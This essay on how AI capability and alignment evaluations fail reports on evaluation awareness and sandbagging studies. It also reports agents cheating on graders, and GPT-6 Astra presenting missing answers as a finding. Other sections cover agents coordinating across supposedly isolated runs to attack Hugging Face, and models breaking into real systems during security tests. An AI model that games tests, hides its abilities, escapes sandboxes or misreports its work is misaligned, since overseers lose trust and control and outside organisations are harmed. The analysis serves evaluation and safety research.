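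In the models whose activations Nayan and colleagues could examine, probes separated tests from real use with a score above 0.98, even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. The information was still inside the models, although they no longer reported it correctly. Because a probe can find information that a model never uses, they also altered the activations along the direction the probe had found. This changed the models' performance on three other tasks, while random alterations did not, so at least some of the information affects what the models do. They concentrated this part of the work on two small Gemma models, with one billion and four billion parameters.

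A model that scored high on one measure did not reliably score high on another. Of 15 correlations between the measures, only one was significant, a strong link (−0.79) between how well a model sorted transcripts and how it responded to different descriptions of a harmful request. The lack of other significant correlations is less informative, because with 37 models or fewer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.3 in magnitude to reach significance. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, with at most 32 billion parameters, so their exact scores are weak evidence about Mythos 5.2. The warning about method still applies, because an evaluator who reports that a model "mentioned being tested in 5% of runs" has measured one of several things, which may not be the one that affects the result.

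### Does awareness change behaviour?

The most direct way to find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is to add or remove that awareness. Apollo and OpenAI did this in their 2025 study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from taking covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. They edited the model's written reasoning to add or remove mentions of a test, then let the model continue. According to Hobbhahn, covert actions became more common when they removed the mentions and less common when they added them.

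The training had at least doubled how often models mentioned tests, so some of the improvement it brought may have been limited to tests. The experiment shows that a written thought about a test can influence what the model does next, but it can't examine awareness that never appears in the reasoning.

Activation steering can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers identify a pattern in the model's activations that is associated with a concept, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. Anthropic found that patterns related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger in Sonnet 4.5 during training, and it suppressed them during alignment tests. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer, so awareness of tests accounted for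 only part of its good record.

Steering disturbs a model's activations and may make it behave worse simply because it is thinking less well, so Anthropic compared its results with those of random alterations. However, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites a replication in an open-weight model in which unrelated patterns could have as much effect as the ones meant to suppress awareness. A commenter in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion thread about the technique, pointed out that Anthropic had not rerun all of its alignment tests with awareness suppressed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, steered several open-weight models. Another version of the study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports significant effects on safety behaviour that differed from model to model.

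Telling the model about the test is a much easier experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

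Four days earlier, peralice had published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious. The new result may already have overturned that assumption, but it is tentative, as peralice stresses. It comes from a few days' work on one environment, chosen because earlier tests had suggested it would be the most telling. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, the model exploited the flaw. It seems to have learned to avoid cheating where the trap is easy to recognise, which is a bigger problem for honeypot tests than for people who rely on the model being about as honest as its predecessor in everyday use.

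OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tried a similar intervention in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents heed warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar situations during real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and naming the wrong objective moved performance in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

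The same pattern appeared when nobody told the models anything. According to Infobae, agents that correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, while those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded in 22.8%. The second group apparently mistook a genuine warning for a trick and ignored it.

This may explain why peralice's line had an effect. It tells the model both that it is in a benchmark and that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may differ from OpenAI's models, or from every model before it. Testing a line that mentions a benchmark but not its purpose could help separate the two explanations.

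Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in the test than with real users, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the usual fear that models behave better when observed. OpenAI now treats awareness of being tested as something that can make a test overstate or understate misbehaviour.

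Some of the effects that people attribute to test awareness may not be specific to tests. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests under several descriptions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. If the models had been more careful only to impress the grader, they should have complied more often when told that the situation was real than when told about the grader, but they complied slightly less often. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes models more careful.

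A few effects were much larger than the averages. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. When a language model graded the responses, only 21 of 140 combinations of model and description showed a significant change. When a list of keywords was used instead, only one did. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent analysis of 32,000 responses from six models, found that the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than statements about tests in the models' reasoning. This correlation does not rule out unstated awareness of being tested as the cause.

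Awareness scores can also be a poor guide to how models will differ in behaviour. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model, in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could not be solved without breaking out. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score (36% and 35%), but Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2, which had the highest awareness score, did so in 3.1%. Awareness may have contributed to Mythos 5.2's low rate, but something else must explain most of the difference between the other two.

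### Does it change capability scores?

A model that suspects it is being tested has different reasons to act on that suspicion in a test of behaviour than in a test of capability. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better in tests because recognising one reminds the model of its ethical principles. That mechanism would not lower its score on a programming exercise. Reinforcement learning has also rewarded models for satisfying graders, so a model that recognises a capability test has, if anything, learned to try harder.

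Sometimes it tries in ways the evaluators did not intend. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised which benchmark it was working on, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. This is the clearest case of evaluation awareness affecting a capability test, and it pushed the score up. Cheating of this kind can make a score unusable, but it does not hide a danger. (Decrypting an answer key takes some skill of its own.)

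Recognising a test could lower a model's score without any intention to deceive, if the model mistakes a test of what it can do for a test of what it is willing to do. Zhuang and Aranguri collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to each of 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it suspect a test. The model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it reasoned that the user was testing what it could do, and 80% when it reasoned that the user was testing what it was willing to do.

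Part of that difference could arise because more alarming requests also look more like safety tests. But the gap remained large after averaging the results prompt by prompt, with the model complying in 57% of cases where it suspected a capability test and 25% of those where it suspected a safety test. The study covers one model and requests selected for causing suspicion, so the size of the gap won't carry over to ordinary evaluations.

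Questions in a dangerous-capability evaluation often resemble requests used to test refusals. If an evaluator asks for help with a pathogen and the model refuses because it thinks the evaluator is testing its refusals, its score falls even though it has the knowledge. Evaluators can largely avoid this by testing a version without safety training, as OpenAI did for the experts in its 2024 biology study. Evaluators with access only to the public version have to count refusals separately from wrong answers. The remaining risk is that a model deliberately gives bad answers.

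### Looking for sandbagging

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both far weaker than today's models, could be prompted to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. This result does not show that any model would do so without being asked.

Apollo's sandbagging test gives the model a motive to underperform instead of instructing it to. The model learns that it will take a test of ten multiple-choice questions in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. While working, it finds a document in which the developers say they hope it scores poorly, because a model that does too well will have to undergo unlearning, a procedure that removes knowledge. The evaluators can then compare its score with its score without this motive.

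*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, released in 2026, had the highest rate of stated awareness Apollo had seen in any model. Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet it still took covert actions and sandbagged to protect its deployment. This is puzzling, because a model that knew it was in a honeypot might be expected to behave well. Muse Spark may not have cared who was watching. Or it may have treated the scenario as a game and played the part the documents suggested, in which case its sandbagging is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real capability test.

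Sceptics can fairly object that these experiments explicitly give the model a reason to underperform, whereas an ordinary capability test includes no document saying that a high score will have bad consequences. This objection has weakened as developers have published their safety frameworks, because a model's training data may well now include text saying that crossing a dangerous-capability threshold leads to restrictions. The model would still need a disposition to avoid those restrictions. It would also have to fail believably, on the right tasks and by the right amount, across repeated runs, while evaluators read its reasoning.

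Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, without being caught may be easier than it sounds. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 exercise by the AI Security Institute and others, one team trained several models, some of which secretly underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one, and methods that read the activations raised false alarms. The most dependable remedy was to train the suspect model further on correct solutions to the same kind of task, which tends to restore the hidden performance. Because the sandbagging models were built to underperform, the exercise measures how well auditors would detect sandbagging, not how often it happens.

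Undetected sandbagging would especially weaken null results because it would affect only models with dangerous capabilities to hide. The test in the earlier worked example detects 90% of dangerous models, and the starting probability of danger is 20%. If a third of the dangerous models sandbagged well enough to pass, the detection rate would fall to 60%, and a null result would leave the probability of danger at about 9% instead of 2%.

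Published capability scores show little sign that models hide their abilities when they recognise a test, since the scores mostly keep rising. Mythos 5.2, the most test-aware Claude model so far, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that graders in Anthropic's biology trials estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A model that systematically hid its abilities would be unlikely to beat its predecessor on these tests, but rising scores cannot rule out that it is hiding some of its improvement.

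In OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on some of the biology tests. thezvi worries about test awareness and possible sandbagging there, though more from general unease than because of the scores. A small drop between versions can easily come from chance or from changes in training. OpenAI still classed the model at its High threshold for biology, so the drop did not change the decision. Sandbagging can cause a false null result only for a threshold that developers do not already treat as crossed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's second biology threshold is one of these. The evidence on that threshold includes reports by expert teams, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. To hide its ability, the model would have had to give these experts subtly worse help without their noticing.

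Outside reviewers have been more cautious than the developers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in 2026, its main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that the model could not hide misaligned goals, because artificial honeypots reveal less about a model that can recognise them. This also matters for capability evaluations, since the simplest reason to think a model is not sandbagging is that it has no hidden goal to protect.

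In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating covers misaligned behaviour as a whole, so it does not establish whether models sandbag.

Anthropic kept the rating for Mythos 5.2 at low. It acknowledged that the model was better at acting covertly than earlier ones, which weakened several steps of its safety argument, but judged that the conclusions had enough other support. thezvi tentatively accepts the rating but worries that Anthropic describes each new model by how it differs from the last. A series of differences that each look too small to matter could add up until no one assessing the latest model from scratch would accept the original argument.

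## Which assumptions about the test itself failed in 2026?

Even a model that hides nothing will get a misleading score if the test does not work as its designers believe. Events in the summer of 2026 contradicted three assumptions that evaluators had long held: that an agent that passes a task has solved it, that the test environment isolates each agent from the outside world and from other agents, and that testing shortly before release is early enough.

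### A passed task is a solved task

Automated graders usually check an agent's result, not how the agent reached it. A grader may run hidden tests on the agent's program or check its answer to a capture-the-flag puzzle. This works as long as doing the task is easier for the agent than bypassing the check.

Trusting such checks once did little harm. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agents had succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of runs on one set of capture-the-flag puzzles and in a similar share on a benchmark of software repairs. The share was 4.8% on an internal benchmark where agents sometimes crashed the server instead of exploiting a known flaw as required. These are lower bounds, since the search could miss cases, but errors of this size would rarely change a conclusion.

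In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

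METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to about 71 hours when METR excluded those runs, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Whether this task lies within the 50% time horizon therefore depends on how the evaluator scores the five cheating runs.

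Each rule requires guessing what the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting cheating as failure ignores that the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even under the usual rule, it ran from 5 to 40 hours.

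METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours was well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. The tasks were already becoming too easy for the best models. METR (2026) had warned in March that its results increasingly depended on choices in the analysis. It gave the example of a statistical correction that shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but the treatment of cheating made a far bigger difference.

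METR instead judged the danger from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

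This was a sensible fallback, but weaker evidence than a measurement. An evaluator who estimates a new model's capability from the trend assumes that the model has not jumped ahead of the trend, and an evaluation should detect such jumps. The other benchmark scores could have revealed one, but they came from the developer, and cheating may have affected them too. For a model close to the threshold, this kind of evidence would not be enough.

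Sol was an extreme case of a common problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute had checked for cheating attempted it in some of its security tasks. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks that how developers train a model matters as well as how capable it is.

AISI also found that evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and has people read transcripts before it publishes capability results. As far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. These checks take more work as larger token budgets lead to longer transcripts.

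In one test, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to pass and ran code on an outside server to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### A test is sealed off and each run is separate

Evaluators run agents in a sandbox to test dangerous skills without causing harm. They usually also assume the runs are separate from one another, since a score is supposed to describe what one agent can do.

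In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether they can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research later investigated what happened and reported it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

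OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and obtained credentials, some internal data and private code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

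OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the details better, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so finding the same answers elsewhere would not have helped. But as METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

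Faulty tasks contributed to the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If all 198 are impossible, even a perfect agent could score at most 78% without cheating, and failures on those tasks would not measure a model's ability.

Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason longer. Evaluators who raise token budgets to avoid underestimating a model therefore give it more opportunity to leave the test.

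The threat models behind most dangerous-capability evaluations did not include an attack like this one. In the misuse scenarios, a person obtains a model and directs it at a target. But nobody asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. ARC Evals had worried since 2023 about a model acting on its own, but it pictured one system acquiring resources and copying itself, not hundreds of separately launched agents pooling their discoveries. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are constrained by human limits on attention and coordination.

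The incident also exposed a gap in tests of isolated agents, which cannot measure what agents can do as a group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR is cautious about how impressive the milestones were, though, and the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

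METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the prototype, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs, in which the company found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during Irregular's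 tests for the same reason.

Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation, which found a fourth case from January 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that nothing was real accompanied reckless behaviour, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model that suspects a test will behave better than it otherwise would.

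Leaving an internet connection open in a supposedly sealed test would be a mistake in any year, but it mattered less when agents struggled to find a number on Wikipedia. AISI, by contrast, opened the connection on purpose because real attackers have internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, all but two by Mythos 5, against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs that July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

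Separate runs affected one another here too. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough", which makes the judgment a clear example of a period-bound assumption.

OpenAI responded by blocking outbound connections from its research environment, removing the shared service and stopping work on the prototype. AISI now requires a reason for each decision to allow internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These precautions may make capability results less realistic. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to balance realism against risk. An evaluator who reports a null result from a tightly sealed test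 should at least state which tools and connections the model lacked.

### Risk begins at release

Most safety frameworks require developers to test a model before releasing it publicly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash-testing a car. Testing before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from customers. METR acknowledges that its early work, like that of AISI and Apollo Research, focused on this kind of testing.

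METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public before it is released. Someone may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals during internal use or training. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, even if the developer withdraws the model from public use. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to secure the weights earlier. It still considered pre-release tests necessary.

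The Hugging Face incident strongly supports METR's argument, since a rule that applies only at release would not have covered the prototype. There were also warnings during development. According to OpenAI, agents left notes for one another on the shared service during training in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. In late June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded the service, which failed in early July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages.

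In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a model's final checkpoint, the version about to be released, could not have caught incidents like this one because the problem arose much earlier. It wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

This is clearly right about the prototype, which had no final checkpoint to test. It is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. METR had already found an unusual amount of cheating when it tested the finished Sol in June, although it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. Earlier capability tests would not have been enough by themselves either, since OpenAI was running one on an unreleased model when the attack began. The most useful warnings were in the training records and security alerts, which outside evaluators do not normally see.

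Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July just before the incident, explains how outsiders could examine such records. They could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data, or review how the developer responded when something went wrong. Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Apollo thinks signs of scheming may appear during training and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint, but is very uncertain about this. This matters for capability results because a scheming model might also sandbag.

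#### Access, secrecy and cost

Developers have little reason to open their training runs to outsiders who have not shown they can learn anything from the access, but outsiders need that access to develop methods for doing so. Apollo proposes that developers start small, by running outsiders' tests on their own checkpoints or by sharing data from an old training run or a short stretch of a newer one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialist expertise, but says they cannot replace internal teams, who know their systems far better.

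METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much access matters. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. The investigators substantially revised their report each time. Until the third visit, they had mistaken part of an agent's name for a project phase.

Training data is easier to protect than a new training method. The data is mainly valuable in bulk, so Apollo suggests that outsiders analyse it on the developer's computers, with limits on how much they can take away. A new training method may fit into a few sentences, and an evaluator who has learned it cannot forget it, so Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements to protect it. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip manufacturers already handle sensitive information from competing clients.

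Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* that evaluators also have secrets, since they need to keep some test questions private for the results to remain meaningful. Apollo's easiest first step, in which the developer runs the outsider's tests, would reveal those questions to the developer.

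Confidentiality can also limit what evaluators publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on Sol and had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Deeper access would probably make more of an evaluator's conclusions depend on non-public information.

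Apollo is optimistic about cost, mainly because outsiders could examine a training run while it is in progress, whereas testing the final checkpoint can delay a release. This addresses delay but not expense. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits during its six days at OpenAI, which provided them free. Few evaluators could pay for that themselves, and accepting it from developers makes them more dependent on the companies they assess. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the speed of development were already straining evaluators in July.

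Testing throughout development can also weaken the final result. In a comment on Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, nostalgebraist objected that a pass is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer keeps testing and adjusting the model until a version passes. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous version 10% of the time and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous versions passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Versions from the same training run are likely to fail for similar reasons, so the real figure would probably be lower. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of the training process. Apollo's proposed review of development decisions would help outsiders see how many versions the developer had tried.

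Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. This is far more access than evaluators usually get when testing a final checkpoint. As at OpenAI, however, it came only after models had attacked real systems.

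## Do outdated assumptions always make models look safer than they are?

Most of the errors described so far made models look too safe. Evaluators who withheld tools, capped tokens or exempted small models could miss what other people would get out of the same systems. But evaluators also have to infer from a test what a model can do in the world, and they often overestimate it, so not every old estimate of danger should go up.

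### Upper bounds and lower bounds

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed whether models that OpenAI might build in the next six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire computing resources and keep them despite efforts to shut the models down. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes on software tasks. METR extrapolated from past growth on pessimistic assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to pose either danger.

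METR treated these figures as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because agents had rarely done as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many of METR's hour-long programming tasks but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no gain in productivity, even on short tasks.

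If a test exaggerates what a model can do and the model still falls short of the threshold, that result makes the case for safety more convincing. The exaggeration also makes a high score weaker evidence of danger.

AISI reads its capped scores the other way, as lower bounds, because a larger token budget might have raised them. Both readings can be right. Let c be an agent's success rate on a test with a token cap, u its rate on the same test without the cap, and w its rate at the corresponding task in the world. AISI's point is that c is no higher than u, and METR's is that w is usually no higher than u. Neither determines whether c is above or below w, since

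w − c = (u − c) − (u − w).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of capped attempts and would succeed in 50% without the cap. If real-world conditions lower the uncapped rate by 10 percentage points, the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and the capped test understates its real success rate. If they lower it by 40 points, the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and even the capped test overstates its real success rate.

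METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. This largely dealt with the first gap, so METR could concentrate on the gap between test results and real-world performance. An evaluator who stops a hacking test while the success rate is still climbing can't call the result an upper bound.

METR's view also applies best to agents working alone, without the human supervision seen in the 2025 espionage campaign or the cooperation seen in the Hugging Face attack. The forecast has held up fairly well. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours in June 2026, and even this uncertain figure is below the worst case for April.

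### Novices in the laboratory

The early RAND and OpenAI studies of biological weapons scored written plans and answers and involved no laboratory work. Models have since become very good at written biology. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. If written knowledge turned easily into practical ability, novices with such a model should do much better in the laboratory than novices without one.

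Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. The task was to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to make a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three with only the internet.

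With groups this small, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised both totals. The pilot was more informative about how people use models. An earlier version of the study used a model with vision and speech, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

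A much larger trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human guidance, to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

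The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 protocol steps the researchers tracked.

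This null result does not rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the upper end of the interval was 2.35, so the data are compatible with models raising completion from 6.6% to about 15%.

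Still, the models helped far less than the researchers, or the experts and forecasters they surveyed, had expected. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly, mistakes that a novice cannot easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Sterile technique may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

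The results on computer-based tasks look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of these tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The 4.16 can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.4, because it measures correct answers and the 1.4 measures finished tasks. But the contrast suggests that an evaluator who tests only written biology will overestimate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

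The trials also count against an assumption that made models look safe, namely that hands-on skill keeps novices out. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The DNA work stopped far more of them, partly because they lacked knowledge, which better models could provide.

### How quickly do the trials go out of date?

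Hong, Kleinman and colleagues could not keep the models fixed throughout their trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they had the newest models only for the last sessions. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. The researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of models with added tools and laboratory automation.

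Both the models and their users have probably improved since then. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outperformed novices who were using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. People may learn to use models better, and agents may need less help from them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for agents, reports that leading models match or exceed experts at work combining biology and software. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol for assembling DNA and ran it on a laboratory robot.

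That demonstration didn't require the manual skill that the trials measured. It doesn't show that a novice could do the same, since someone has to own, load and maintain the robot. But it is a reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting fact about the gap between reading about a task and doing it.

Developers who need an answer before a release may not have time for a laboratory trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus. The trial compared Beam with another model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet, so it could address whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but not how large that danger already was. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial did not measure laboratory skill.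 Its laboratory trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with the quality of their work by giving them tasks from its own staff and grading the results as it would an employee's. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. The models got about as much background as a new employee would, one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

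In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

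Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November met the staff standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

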